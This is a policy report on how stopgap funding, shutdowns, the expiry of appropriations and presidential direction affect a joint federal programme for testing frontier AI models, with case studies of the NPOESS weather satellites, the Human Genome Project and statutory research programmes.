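These cost-sharing methods all require each agency to have money when the joint work begins. In most years the agencies have no regular appropriation when the fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress may finish their separate bills months apart. Two agencies can agree on a test in September, but by February one may have a full year's money while the other has furloughed staff.

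### How a stopgap sets the amount

The continuing resolution in force in late 2026, the Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027, covers 1 October to 11 December. Section 101 provides "such amounts as may be necessary" to continue fiscal 2026 work at the rate in that year's spending acts, rather than a listed amount for each account. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) gives the usual calculation, which multiplies the annual amount by the fraction of the year the stopgap covers.

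An agency that had $10 million in fiscal 2026 would receive:

- $10 million × 72 ÷ 365 = about $1.97 million for the 72 days to 11 December
- $10 million × 182 ÷ 365 = about $4.99 million in total if Congress extended the stopgap to 31 March

OMB then releases the money, a step called apportionment. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) explains that during a stopgap, OMB issues a bulletin that automatically gives each account its share for the period, and the department divides that share among its programmes. A small office inside a large account, such as CAISI, may therefore get more or less than the formula would give it.

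Other clauses in the 2027 act further limit spending. Section 110 requires agencies to take only the most limited funding action needed to keep existing work going, and section 109 bars grants that would pre-empt Congress's final decisions. Under section 112, OMB can release money for salaries faster to avoid sending staff home, but only after the agency has cut or postponed its other administrative costs. A testing office that ran short would first have to put off travel and office equipment purchases.

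The stopgap money is also not a bonus. Under section 107, whatever an agency spends counts against its regular appropriation once Congress passes one.

### Why a planned increase has to wait

Suppose Congress intends to double the office's budget from $10 million to $20 million for fiscal 2027. Even if both chambers have written the increase into their bills, the stopgap still uses the fiscal 2026 figure. By 31 March the office would have received $4.99 million, compared with almost $10 million under the new budget.

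If Congress passes the full $20 million that day, the office has about $15 million to commit in the remaining 183 days. It would have to commit an average of about $82,000 a day, up from $27,000, and recruit scientists and negotiate contracts in half the time it had planned. If the appropriation lasts only one year, any money the office has not committed by 30 September expires.

The final amount may also be smaller than last year's. If the office had spent $4.99 million by the end of March and Congress then cut its annual budget to $6 million, it would have about $1 million for the next six months. A careful manager who does not know which bill will pass therefore spends less than the formula allows and leaves vacancies open.

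A new programme normally gets no stopgap money, because Section 104 bars agencies from using it to start or resume an activity for which they had no funds or authority the year before. If the hypothetical four-agency testing programme were new in fiscal 2027, none of the four agencies could use stopgap money to start its part, even if all four appropriations bills contained the full $10 million.

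It can be hard to say what counts as new. CAISI could probably test a newly released model under an existing project, but a new secure facility would have to wait. If Treasury began work on the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with fiscal 2026 money, it has a good case for continuing at that pace. If not, its lawyers would have to show that fiscal 2026 money was available for the purpose.

Section 102 sets a stricter rule for the Defense Department, defining a project down to a subprogramme within a single budget line. The National Security Agency might therefore have to delay a new line of tests that a civilian agency with a broad lump-sum account could treat as existing work.

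Congress can make exceptions, called anomalies, that give a programme more money, a different end date or permission to do something new. OMB sends Congress a list of the anomalies it wants, and Congress decides which to include. The 2027 act lets the Census Bureau spend faster to prepare for the 2030 census and lets the weather agency keep its satellite launches on schedule. It also lets the Defense Department spend up to $2.853 billion on national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer networks, despite the ban on new activities. None of the Commerce Department's anomalies covers AI testing at NIST.

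An anomaly for one agency may do little for a joint programme. If the National Security Agency could start its classified tests in October but CISA had to wait until spring, power and water companies would get no warnings in the meantime.

A stopgap can help an agency that faces a cut. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that the 2027 act kept NASA at $24.4 billion a year, although the administration had asked for $18.8 billion. Most of the Space Force's planned increase from $32 billion to $71 billion had to wait for the regular Defense bill.

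### Who may work during a shutdown

If Congress passes neither a regular appropriation nor a stopgap, the agency's funding lapses and the Antideficiency Act bars its managers from making most new commitments, so it has to shut down much of its work. Employees may keep working if their work falls under the exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, if another law allows it, or if the agency can still pay for it with money from an earlier year. The agency puts the others on unpaid leave, known as furlough.

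Trapnell (2026) writes in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that a funding lapse could furlough hundreds of thousands of federal workers and leave many others working without immediate pay. A 2019 law provides for back pay after the lapse ends.

A CISA analyst helping a city stop an attack on its water system would probably qualify as an emergency worker. A scientist testing whether an unreleased model could write malicious code would have a weaker case, because the danger is less immediate. A shutdown is therefore likely to interrupt preventive testing sooner than it interrupts the response to an attack. The ban on augmentation also stops the other agencies from paying CISA's furloughed staff.

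### How long the money lasts

Congress can make an appropriation available for one year, for several years, or until the agency has spent it ("no-year money"). These periods often differ within one department. According to GAO, Defense Department money typically lasts one year for daily operations, two for research and testing, and three for buying equipment. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, could thus have different deadlines for using the money that pays staff to run a test and the money that funds the research contract to design it.

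| Fiscal 2026 money | Last day for new commitments | If funding lapsed on 12 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year | 30 September 2026 | The agency could not use it for new work, because it has expired |
| Two-year | 30 September 2027 | The agency could keep working until the balance ran out |
| No-year | None | The agency could keep working until the balance ran out |

Suppose CISA, the National Security Agency and an Energy Department laboratory each end September 2026 with $2 million left for joint testing. CISA has one-year money, the National Security Agency has two-year research money and the laboratory has no-year money. On 1 October CISA can no longer use its $2 million for new work, while the other two can still spend their combined $4 million.

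The Congressional Research Service notes that the ban on new activities applies to the money in the stopgap, so agencies can in some circumstances start new work with unexpired money from earlier years. CISA would still have to wait for its regular appropriation before joining that work.

The three also have different reasons to hurry in September. CISA wants to sign a contract before the 30th, perhaps before the test plan is ready, while the laboratory can wait for a better plan. If CISA orders the work from the laboratory under the Economy Act, the laboratory must also commit the money by CISA's deadline.

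GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009) reports that officials at three agencies said multi-year money helped them manage during stopgaps. Such money also gives Congress less control from year to year, and appropriators sometimes treat a large unspent balance as a reason to cut the next request. An agency that saves money to protect a joint programme from delay may therefore find it harder to get more.

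### How often bills are late and what delay costs

Congress usually passes appropriations late. The Congressional Research Service counted 207 continuing resolutions for fiscal years 1977 to 2025, and only three of those 49 years had none. Congress finished all its regular bills on time in only four of the 49 years. For fiscal years 2020 to 2025, no regular bill became law by 1 October.

From fiscal 1998 to 2025, agencies spent an average of 118 days under stopgaps, or until late January, before Congress finished the year's appropriations. The period ranged from 21 to 216 days. These figures count the days until Congress acted on the last bill, so an agency whose own bill passed early had a shorter wait. Sometimes Congress never passes the regular bills and extends the stopgap to the end of September, as it did for all twelve bills in fiscal 2025.

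The effects of delay are harder to establish than its frequency. In 2024, GAO surveyed 90 Defense Department acquisition programmes about the effects of stopgaps over the previous three fiscal years, and 74 replied. Of these, 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts or deliveries, and 22 reported financial effects. Seventeen programmes reported both. The other 33, about 45% of those that replied, reported little or no effect.

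GAO chose the 90 programmes for their large budgets or large changes in funding, so the survey cannot be used to estimate the share of all defence programmes that stopgaps delay. But this selection makes the survey more relevant to new AI testing work, whose planned budgets may also change quickly.

GAO also examined when the department committed its money in fiscal years 2013 to 2023, leaving out two unusual years. In years with stopgaps of three months or less, the department committed 41% of its research and testing money in the first half of the year. In years with longer stopgaps, that share was 31%, and the department committed more in the last quarter. The comparison covers only nine years, but it fits what officials told GAO about waiting for final budgets and then having little time to sign contracts.

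Officials at Joint Base San Antonio in Texas told GAO that a maintenance contract rose from an estimated $579,000 to $1,445,000 after a stopgap delayed it in fiscal 2024. Managers of the F-35 fighter programme estimated that adjusting their plans to stopgaps took 20% of their financial staff's time. In the 2009 study, Bureau of Prisons officials told GAO that a late contract for a prison in West Virginia had added about $5.4 million to the cost, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2009).

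These amounts come from officials who would benefit from earlier funding, and some of the increases probably had other causes as well as a stopgap. GAO says inflation and a tighter schedule can raise a contractor's second quote. It also says the available data often do not allow a precise measure of what stopgaps cost the Defense Department.

Civilian agencies have reported milder effects. GAO's *Federal Budget* (2022) looked at programmes in the Departments of Agriculture, Education, and Health and Human Services. Officials there said stopgaps slowed hiring, made planning harder and added paperwork, but the agencies kept providing services without major disruption. Many agencies have learned to expect the delay, and GAO's *Budget Issues* (2018) suggests some can move contract and grant awards to later in the year.

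A frontier AI testing programme can adapt in this way less easily than established services can, because developers decide when to release their models. If a company offers CAISI a model in November that it plans to release in December, a test in April is much less useful. Slow hiring may also be a bigger problem for a small centre that competes with AI companies for specialists.

### Fiscal 2026: four laws and three shutdowns

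Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025 with a 43-day shutdown, the longest to affect most of the government. It ended on 12 November, when President Trump signed a law that funded agencies under three of the twelve annual appropriations bills for the full year. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025) explains that agencies under the other nine, including all eight bodies that matter most for frontier AI, received stopgap funding through 30 January 2026.

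Congress then dealt with those nine bills in groups. The House considered the Commerce, Justice and Science bill on 8 January (Congressional Record, 2026), and it became law later that month together with the Energy and Water bill. CAISI, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Energy laboratories therefore had full-year funding when the stopgap ran out.

The other five AI oversight bodies did not, and their funding lapsed on 31 January. On 3 February the House voted 217 to 214 for a package that ended the lapse, and the President signed it the same day. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, the package included the Defense and Financial Services bills but gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, only a two-week stopgap. That ran out on 14 February, and the department had no regular funding until 30 April, a gap of 76 days.

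| Agencies | Spending bill | Full-year funding became law | Days of lapsed funding in fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce, Justice, Science | January 2026 | 43 |
| Energy Department laboratories | Energy and Water Development | January 2026 | 43 |
| National Security Agency, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Defense | 3 February 2026 | 47 |
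| Treasury, Federal Trade Commission | Financial Services and General Government | 3 February 2026 | 47 |
| CISA | Homeland Security | 30 April 2026 | 123 |

The last column counts both the first and last day of each lapse. Some work continued during the lapses because some employees had emergency duties and some programmes had money left from earlier years.

From mid-February to the end of April, CAISI could hire, the National Security Agency could sign research contracts and Treasury could start new projects that its appropriation allowed. CISA could use only its emergency staff and any money left from earlier appropriations. If the other agencies had found a serious weakness in March, CISA might have been able to treat an urgent warning as emergency work, but it would have had more trouble justifying a meeting to plan how to handle future warnings.

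The last of the eight bodies received its full-year appropriation on 30 April, which left 153 days of the fiscal year. Suppose the hypothetical $40 million testing programme had been new that year, and Congress had given each agency its full $10 million. If CISA's staff could turn test results into warnings for 40 models a year, they would have handled about 17 by 30 September, less than half the programme's target, even though Congress had funded it in full.

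Separate bills also protected some agencies. Because Congress finished the Commerce and Energy bills in January, CAISI and the laboratories avoided both later shutdowns. If Congress had insisted on passing all nine remaining bills together, the dispute over immigration enforcement could have left all eight AI oversight bodies without money until the end of April. In a year like that, an agency that can do useful tests alone is better off with its own bill, although a joint programme would still have lacked CISA's part.

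### Fiscal 2027 up to early December 2026

Congress started earlier on the next stopgap because both parties wanted to avoid another long shutdown. The House passed a version by 220 votes to 205 on 21 July, and the Senate amended and passed it by 90 to 6 on 8 August. The House accepted the changes by 370 to 48 on 1 September, as Smith reports, and the President signed the act the next day. Agencies therefore kept working on 1 October, but their funding stayed at fiscal 2026 amounts and the ban on new activities still applied.

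Congress had not enacted any regular bill by 30 November, so all eight AI oversight bodies were still in that position. In late November OMB asked Congress for anomalies in a further stopgap to 31 March 2027. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists the main ones, including $2 billion more for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and more than $20 billion for submarines. It does not mention any for AI testing.

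In early December negotiators were moving towards a stopgap lasting into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*, but they had not agreed on one. Democrats wanted it to restrict military action against Iran. House Appropriations Committee chair Tom Cole still preferred a package that would last until 30 September. If that package continued last year's amounts, an office waiting for an increase would get it in fiscal 2027 only through an anomaly.

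If the talks failed, funding would lapse on 12 December for the third time in 2026. CAISSI and the Energy laboratories had regular appropriations during the February lapse, but this time none of the eight bodies did, so all would lose their current funding. Agencies with unexpired money from earlier years could continue for a while, and the rest would have to rely on emergency staff.

Congress could also finish a few bills in December and postpone the others. Akin thinks it would most likely finish the agriculture bill and the military construction and veterans bill, neither of which funds any of the eight.

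A stopgap to March would leave the final amounts to a new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. They could change the increases and cuts in the existing bills, although the President would still have to sign the new versions. Akin notes that appropriators would have to finish the fiscal 2027 bills while starting work on fiscal 2028. The President's budget request for fiscal 2028 is due on 1 February, so CAISSI and its partners may have to request money for that year before they know how much they have for fiscal 2027.

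## What presidential direction can do without new money

The President can't appropriate money or end a lapse in funding, but he directs most of the officials who decide how to use the money Congress has provided, and he proposes the next budget. He can therefore order CAISI and its partners to work together, settle disputes between them and put the same programme into several departments' budget requests. His tools range from task forces, which have little effect on agency budgets, to OMB's control over what agencies may request and when they may spend.

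### Task forces, orders and committees

A task force such as the Super Intelligence Force can bring agency heads together and get them to agree on who will test what, but the ban on joint financing makes it hard for the task force to have its own staff.

An executive order can direct how agencies use their existing legal powers and money, but it cannot give them more money. It can name a lead agency and set deadlines. Most modern orders end with a clause that makes them "subject to the availability of appropriations". Suppose an order required CISA to warn power and water companies about risks in 40 new models a year. If CISA's cybersecurity account covered such warnings, CISA would have to pay for them by postponing other work. If the account had no money left, or Congress had barred the warnings, the order could not make them lawful.

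The closing clauses usually also preserve the OMB director's role in budget proposals, so the next budget request need not include money for a task in the order. They also give outsiders no right to enforce the order in court, so a water company could not sue CISA for missing the deadline.

The National Security Council and the National Science and Technology Council have standing committees of officials from several agencies. If staff can't agree, they can send the dispute up to deputies, then to cabinet members and then to the President. These committees meet for years, so they can follow a programme through several budgets, but they still depend on each agency to request its own share of the funding.

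OMB and the White House science office also send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities, normally before the departments submit their budget requests. The memorandum for fiscal 2027 put AI among the top priorities. An Energy Department scientist who wanted money for AI testing could cite it when competing for funds within her department. But the memorandum assigns no amounts, and an agency can respond by relabeling existing projects. It covers research, so it does little for work such as CISA's warnings.

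### OMB's power over requests and releases

OMB's annual review has more effect because it sets the amount each department requests. If the Department of Homeland Security left CISA's $10 million out of its request, OMB could put it back and take $10 million from the Defense request to pay for it, a trade no appropriations subcommittee can make. Once the President sends Congress his budget, OMB's rules also bar officials from lobbying for more than he requested.

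Congress does not have to follow the trade, and the Defense subcommittee could keep the $10 million for something else.

In *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control*, Eloise Pasachoff (2016) argued that scholars had studied OMB's review of regulations closely but neglected its control through the budget. She described how OMB's career budget examiners influence policy as agencies prepare their requests and spend their appropriations, and through management initiatives. For example, an examiner can tell an agency to drop a project or ask for a plan before releasing money. Pasachoff thought this influence could make the government more coherent and more responsive to an elected President, but that it weakened accountability because the negotiations are confidential and policy choices can look like technical budget decisions.

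Her account suggests that OMB could notice a gap in a joint programme, but it doesn't show that OMB usually will. Different OMB offices have usually handled the defence and intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, and Commerce and Homeland Security. Unless a senior official asks for a combined review, one examiner may cut CISA's share without knowing that three other agencies depend on it.

OMB can attach conditions when it apportions money appropriated by Congress. For instance, it could require CAISI and the National Security Agency to agree on a test plan before either receives its money for joint tests. It could also release more of CISA's money early in the fiscal year if several models were due in the autumn.

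| Tool | What it could do about CISA's missing $10 million | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task force | Get the agencies to agree on which warnings matter most | It has no money to give CISA |
| Executive order | Make CISA put the warnings ahead of other work that its account covers | CISA has to give up the other work |
| Standing committee | Take a dispute over CISA's share to cabinet level | Each agency still requests its own money |
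| Research memorandum | Strengthen the case for related research in the next request | It assigns no amounts |
| OMB budget review | Put the $10 million in the President's request | Congress may refuse it |
| Apportionment | Release CISA's existing money earlier | The annual total stays the same |

### Limits on withholding money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the use of apportionment to block spending. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programmes he opposed. A President who wants to cancel funding must send Congress a rescission proposal. The executive branch may then withhold the money for up to 45 days of continuous congressional session, but must release it if Congress does not pass the cancellation.

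A President may also delay spending, which the Act calls a deferral. He must notify Congress, and he may defer spending only to prepare for contingencies, to achieve savings through efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law allows it. Disagreement with the programme is not a lawful reason. GAO separately accepts ordinary delays that agencies need in order to spend money properly. OMB could therefore probably hold back testing money for a few weeks while CAISSI finished a workable plan, but it could not hold the money all year just because the President had turned against testing.

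GAO applied the Impoundment Control Act to apportionment in a 2020 decision on military aid for Ukraine. In the summer of 2019, OMB had used footnotes in its apportionments to stop the Defense Department from committing about $214 million. GAO found that OMB broke the law by withholding the money for a policy reason. OMB disagreed, and the hold had ended before GAO issued its decision.

Enforcement is slow, especially near the end of a fiscal year. In late August 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid that would expire before Congress's 45-day review period ended. GAO considers such late proposals unlawful, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of the aid frozen while the litigation continued. In a joint testing programme, the same tactic would threaten CISA's one-year money more than the National Security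 Agency's two-year research money.

### The weather satellites

Weather satellites provide the most detailed test of presidential direction over separate budgets. Since the 1960s the government had run two sets of polar-orbiting weather satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the civilian set, and the Air Force ran the military one. On 5 May 1994 President Clinton ordered the agencies to merge them into one programme, which became the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS).

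The merger was meant to save $1.3 billion, according to the House Science Committee (2011). The White House directive, *Convergence of U.S. Polar Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite Systems* (1994), gave the agencies until 1 October to set up a joint programme office. NOAA would operate the satellites, the Defense Department would buy them and NASA would help develop new technology. An executive committee of senior officials from the three agencies would supervise the office.

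The directive also required the joint office to estimate the programme's costs, the committee to approve the estimate, and the agencies to base their annual budget requests to the President on it. The committee was to keep each agency's funding "equitable and sustained". Clinton addressed the directive to the director of OMB as well as to the agencies. This was about as much budget coordination as a President could order without a new law.

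NOAA and the Defense Department each paid half of the programme's main costs, while NASA paid for particular technology projects and studies. NOAA's half came through the bill that funded Commerce, and the Defense Department's half, paid by the Air Force, came through the Defense bill. If neither agency will pay more than the other, the programme gets twice the smaller contribution, so when their shares start out equal, a one-dollar cut by either agency costs the programme two dollars.

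In late 2002 the Defense Department delayed the launch of its last old satellite from 2009 to 2010. Because it would then need the new satellites later, it cut its funding for NPOESS, the programme it shared with NOAA to build them, by about $65 million over fiscal years 2004 to 2007. According to programme officials cited in GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2004), NOAA could not provide more than Defense did, so it cut its share too. If the cuts were equal, the programme lost about $130 million.

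The cut made sense for the Defense Department, but NOAA had not asked for a delay. The first new satellite was supposed to be ready by March 2008 as a spare for NOAA's last old one, but that date slipped 20 months to November 2009. The programme had also planned to have the satellite ready 13 months before launch in case of problems, but the new schedule left less than one month.

The programme office raised its cost estimate by $1.2 billion. According to its figures, a cut of about $130 million led to $518 million of this increase, with $112 million coming from inflation during the delays and $406 million from the slower start and longer contract. The office had some incentive, however, to blame its funders rather than its own management. Most of the remaining increase was for management reserves and costs outside the main contract.

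The cut began within the executive branch. OMB could have restored the Defense Department's share in the President's request without a change in the law, though Congress would still have had to fund it. The 1994 directive told the agencies to sustain their funding, but it gave the committee no way to make the Defense Department do so.

### Rising costs and the committee's disputes

The programme also had serious technical problems. Seven of its 13 planned instruments needed new technology, and the main imaging sensor had problems with its circuits, motors, rotating telescope and power supply. By November 2005 GAO estimated the total cost at more than $10 billion. The increase triggered a cost-control law that required the Defense Department to decide whether the programme should continue.

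The department kept the programme but cut it from six satellites to four and from 13 instruments to nine. The figures in the table come from GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010).

| Date of estimate | Total cost ($bn) | Demonstration satellite | First main satellite | Second main satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | 7.0 | May 2006 | April 2009 | June 2011 |
| September 2004 | 8.1 | October 2006 | November 2009 | June 2011 |
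| June 2006 | 12.5 | January 2010 | January 2013 | January 2016 |
| December 2008 | 13.95 | January 2010 | January 2013 | January 2016 |
| June 2009 | 14.95 | January 2011 | March 2014 | May 2016 |

GAO made the last cost estimate. The later estimates covered only four main satellites, so the total cost per satellite rose from about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion.

Decision makers gave priority to weather forecasting in the 2006 cuts and removed several instruments for measuring the climate and conditions in space. GAO reported in 2008 that the programme could restore seven removed or reduced sensors if somebody outside the programme office paid for them. Climate scientists wanted many of those measurements, but neither of the two main funders would delay its weather satellites to keep them. The agencies later found ways to restore two of the instruments.

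The executive committee struggled to make lasting decisions. Its members were supposed to include the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, who had the final say over the programme's cost and schedule. According to GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009), nobody holding that post had ever attended a meeting. The Under Secretary of the Air Force went instead, but had no authority to make acquisition decisions.

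The committee agreed on a new cost and schedule plan, but the absent official's office overruled it, and the agencies spent several months renegotiating. The three agencies took more than two years to revise their agreement. The Commerce Secretary and NASA's administrator had already signed the revised version when the Defense official refused to, and the argument over whether he should "consult with" or "coordinate with" the committee lasted more than a year.

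Defense officials told GAO that the under secretary's absence was not the root cause, and they complained that NOAA officials filtered what the committee heard. NOAA rejected this. Even when the committee agreed on an action, it often failed to check the result. GAO identified 18 actions the committee had ordered between March 2007 and December 2008 and could confirm that the committee had completed only seven.

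Independent reviewers in 2009 gave the programme a low chance of success. They wanted a budget with an 80% chance of covering the real cost, while the existing plan used 50%. In *Testimony of Sherburne B. Abbott*, Abbott (2010) told Congress on behalf of the White House science office that the reviewers expected the Defense Department to find the safer budget unaffordable. A programme small enough to fit the existing budget would not meet NOAA's and NASA's needs, so the reviewers concluded that the White House would have to choose.

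Abbott led a White House task force on the problem from August 2009. On 1 February 2010, the science office director, the OMB director and the national security adviser ended the joint purchase. NOAA would buy satellites for the afternoon orbit with NASA's help, the Defense Department would handle the early-morning orbit, and European satellites would continue to cover mid-morning. The agencies kept their shared ground system, which had worked well.

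The split did not solve all of the programme's problems. In 2010 NOAA expected its part alone to cost $11.9 billion, including $2.9 billion it had already spent on NPOESS. GAO warned that separating the programmes could cause more delays and that each agency might stop supporting the other's needs. The demonstration satellite launched in October 2011, more than five years late, and NOAA's first full satellite followed in November 2017. The Defense Department cancelled its own replacement programme in 2012.

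### How much the split funding mattered

The White House's *Restructuring the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010) said the programme could not succeed with its existing management and budget structures. Abbott called the governance structure the major obstacle. Both accounts came from the administration that had just decided to split the programme, but GAO and the independent reviewers had found similar problems earlier.

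| Problem | Cause | Would a single budget have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA cut its share after the Defense Department did | Split funding | Yes, if the agency that held the budget also cared about NOAA's schedule |
| Climate instruments had to find outside money | Split funding and tight budgets | Perhaps, but the agency in charge could still have cut them |
| Imaging sensor kept failing tests | Technology and poor workmanship | No, although a larger reserve would have made repairs easier |
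| Defense Department overruled the committee | Management | Only if one person also had the final decision |
| Programme office had too few experienced engineers | Management | Probably not |

The $518 million linked to the funding cut is about 7% of the cost growth from $7 billion to almost $15 billion. The full effect was probably larger because money problems made the technical problems worse. In 2009, for example, the programme office stopped or delayed other work to pay for repairs to two sensors. Officials expected recent sensor faults and the stopping and restarting of that other work to add about $370 million in total, but gave no separate figure for each.

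Agencies also sometimes failed to ask for money that might have helped. SpaceNews' *GAO*, an account of a congressional hearing, reports that NOAA and the Defense Department did not seek extra funding for fiscal 2006 and 2007. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, testified that more money in those years would lower the total cost, but its estimate calls for some caution because the company would have received much of that money.

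A National Academies committee later found that sharing satellite missions between agencies typically adds complexity and cost. Its report drew on eight case studies and testimony, according to Explore Deep Space, and named different budget cycles and congressional oversight among the causes. The committee noted that the projects agencies consider sharing are often complex to begin with. Some would have gone over budget anyway. The Air Force's missile-warning satellites more than doubled in cost even though one department bought them alone.

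Unlike a shared NPOESS spacecraft, a model test does not have to suit every agency. If CAISI and the National Security Agency disagree about a test, each can usually run its own version and share the results. A joint secure facility would be more like NPOESS, because the agencies would have to agree on one design and one opening date. Splitting its cost equally would be particularly risky, since a cut by one agency could reduce what all the others pay.

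### Research on coordination

Freeman and Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that Congress will keep giving related duties to several agencies and that merging those agencies won't remove the problem. They recommend better coordination instead. Congress can require one agency to consult another, and agencies can sign formal agreements or write a policy together, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did when they issued joint rules on car emissions and fuel economy in 2010.

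Freeman and Rossi expect that the benefits of coordination will often outweigh the extra time and effort, and they see a large role for the President. Coordination can combine agencies' expertise and prevent contradictory rules while leaving more than one agency able to notice a mistake. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, used their research to recommend reforms to joint rulemaking, agreements between agencies and consultation.

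Biber (2012) welcomed the article in a response and described the choice between combining decisions and dividing them as a permanent problem. NPOESS went badly after the government combined two programmes, so a case for coordination can't assume that closer integration is better. Freeman and Rossi were writing mainly about regulation. Two agencies can issue a rule together if each has the legal authority and some staff time, but a joint testing programme needs each of them to have money every year.

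Agencies often cooperate without an order. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites earlier research finding that most policymaking between agencies is voluntary. Presidential direction may therefore help most where agencies have a real conflict, or where a useful task is expensive for the agency that must do it.

GAO has tried to turn experience of this kind into practical advice. Its 2023 guide to collaboration between agencies lists eight leading practices:

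- define common outcomes
- ensure accountability
- bridge organisational cultures
- identify and sustain leadership
- clarify roles and responsibilities
- include the relevant participants
- make good use of resources and information
- write agreements down and keep them up to date

In the guide, GAO also tells agencies to settle how they will pay for the work and check whether the law permits them to fund it jointly. GAO drew the guide's eight practices from research on collaboration, its own audits and advice from specialists. For the 2012 version, it interviewed 13 experts and analysed 45 of its earlier reports. This is a reasonable way to find recurring problems, but it can't show how much adopting all eight practices would improve a programme, because GAO did not compare otherwise similar programmes with and without them.

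NPOESS had several of these features: a written agreement, assigned roles and a committee with senior members from each agency. But the most powerful official did not attend, and the agencies wanted different things from the satellites. Anyone applying GAO's list to AI testing would need to check whether each agency's representative can commit its money.

### Speed and staying power

Presidential direction is faster than legislation. Clinton's directive gave the agencies less than five months to open a joint office for a programme worth billions of dollars. A President could give CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency a common test plan within weeks if the agencies already had the staff and authority to carry it out.

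The President can also settle disputes that no agency head can. The White House ended the NPOESS dispute within six months of setting up its task force. Under a presidential order, voters also know whom to hold responsible. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination by statute, by contrast, can blur who is accountable and weaken the President's control over the agencies.

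But Presidents had the same authority over NPOESS for the previous 15 years, while the agencies argued over cost, schedules and the wording of their agreement. White House staff can give close attention to only a few programmes at a time. Testing might get that attention after a serious AI incident and lose it a year later, when the agencies are preparing the next budget.

Orders can also give agencies work without the money to do it. Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, for example, came too late to be included in the President's fiscal 2027 budget request. An agency with a new task and an unchanged appropriation will usually take staff from older work, do the new task slowly, or wait for the next budget. The President may get credit for acting quickly even if little happens.

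A later President can revoke an executive order on his first day in office. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The testing centre at NIST survived under new names. NIST still had its appropriation and its own legal authority to do the work, neither of which came from the order.

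## Joint programmes created by statute with separate agency budgets

When Congress wants several agencies to keep working together beyond one administration, it often passes a single act, which a President can't revoke alone. The act names the agencies, requires a common plan and creates a small coordination office, but each agency still gets its own money through its own appropriations bill. Congress has used this model since about 1990 for research on climate, computing, nanotechnology, quantum technology and AI.

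A statute that creates a joint programme can also require regular reports to Congress, recommend a funding amount for each agency, and give agencies the permission they need to share the coordination office's costs. Agencies have sometimes coordinated without any of these provisions.

### The Human Genome Project

In the late 1980s the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department both wanted to sequence all human DNA. NIH funded research on genes and disease, while the Energy Department had long studied how radiation damages DNA. In 1988 a National Research Council committee recommended that one agency lead the work. The two agencies instead signed a memorandum of understanding that autumn, and each kept its own budget.

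Congress funded NIH's part of the Human Genome Project through the health bill and the Energy Department's part through the energy and water bill. In fiscal 1990 NIH had about $60 million for the project and the Energy Department about $27 million. The agencies wrote a joint five-year plan and shared their data, but each paid for its own staff and laboratories. The Energy Department's laboratories concentrated on chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, while NIH and several foreign funders paid for most of the rest. The project finished in April 2003, two years early, and cost less than the $3 billion its planners expected.

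NIH and the Energy Department ran a long, expensive programme without a joint founding statute, but they had favourable conditions. Both had wanted to lead, so neither needed much persuading to ask for money, and Congress kept providing more. From 1998 they were also racing a private company, Celera Genomics, to the same result. If Congress had cut the Energy Department's share, work on three chromosomes would have slowed while NIH carried on with the others.

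### Two presidential initiatives that became law

The US Global Change Research Program began as a presidential initiative in 1989, and Congress wrote it into law in November 1990. The law requires a committee of agency officials to write a ten-year research plan, set out each agency's role in it and revise it at least every three years. Under the U.S. Code's *United States Global Change Research Program*, the committee's executive secretary stays on the payroll of one of the agencies. Each agency pays for its own research. NASA has usually reported more than half of the programme's spending, because satellites are expensive.

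The act also calls for a scientific assessment of global change at least every four years. When the George W. Bush administration missed its deadlines for a new plan and a new assessment, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal court in California ordered the government to produce both. The groups could not have enforced an executive order in court.

However, a law does not guarantee that the work continues. In April 2025, while the 1990 act was still in force, NASA cancelled the contract that supplied most of the programme's coordination staff, and the Trump administration dismissed the volunteers writing the next assessment.

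President Clinton started the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to support research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre in size. Congress gave it a legal basis in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The National Science and Technology Council oversees the programme and must produce a regular strategic plan and a yearly report on each agency's budget. The act also requires an outside evaluation by the National Research Council. The U.S. Code's *Quadrennial external review of the National Nanotechnology Program* now requires this evaluation every four years, and reviewers must consider whether each agency can meet the programme's goals with the money it has.

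The act recommended separate amounts for five agencies in each of four years. Congress now funds those agencies through three different appropriations bills.

| Agency | Fiscal 2005 ($m) | Fiscal 2008 ($m) | Four-year total ($m) | Current spending bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 385.0 | 476.0 | 1,734.0 | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Energy Department | 317.0 | 415.0 | 1,459.0 | Energy and Water Development |
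| NIST | 68.2 | 84.0 | 307.2 | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| NASA | 34.1 | 42.3 | 153.9 | Commerce, Justice, Science |
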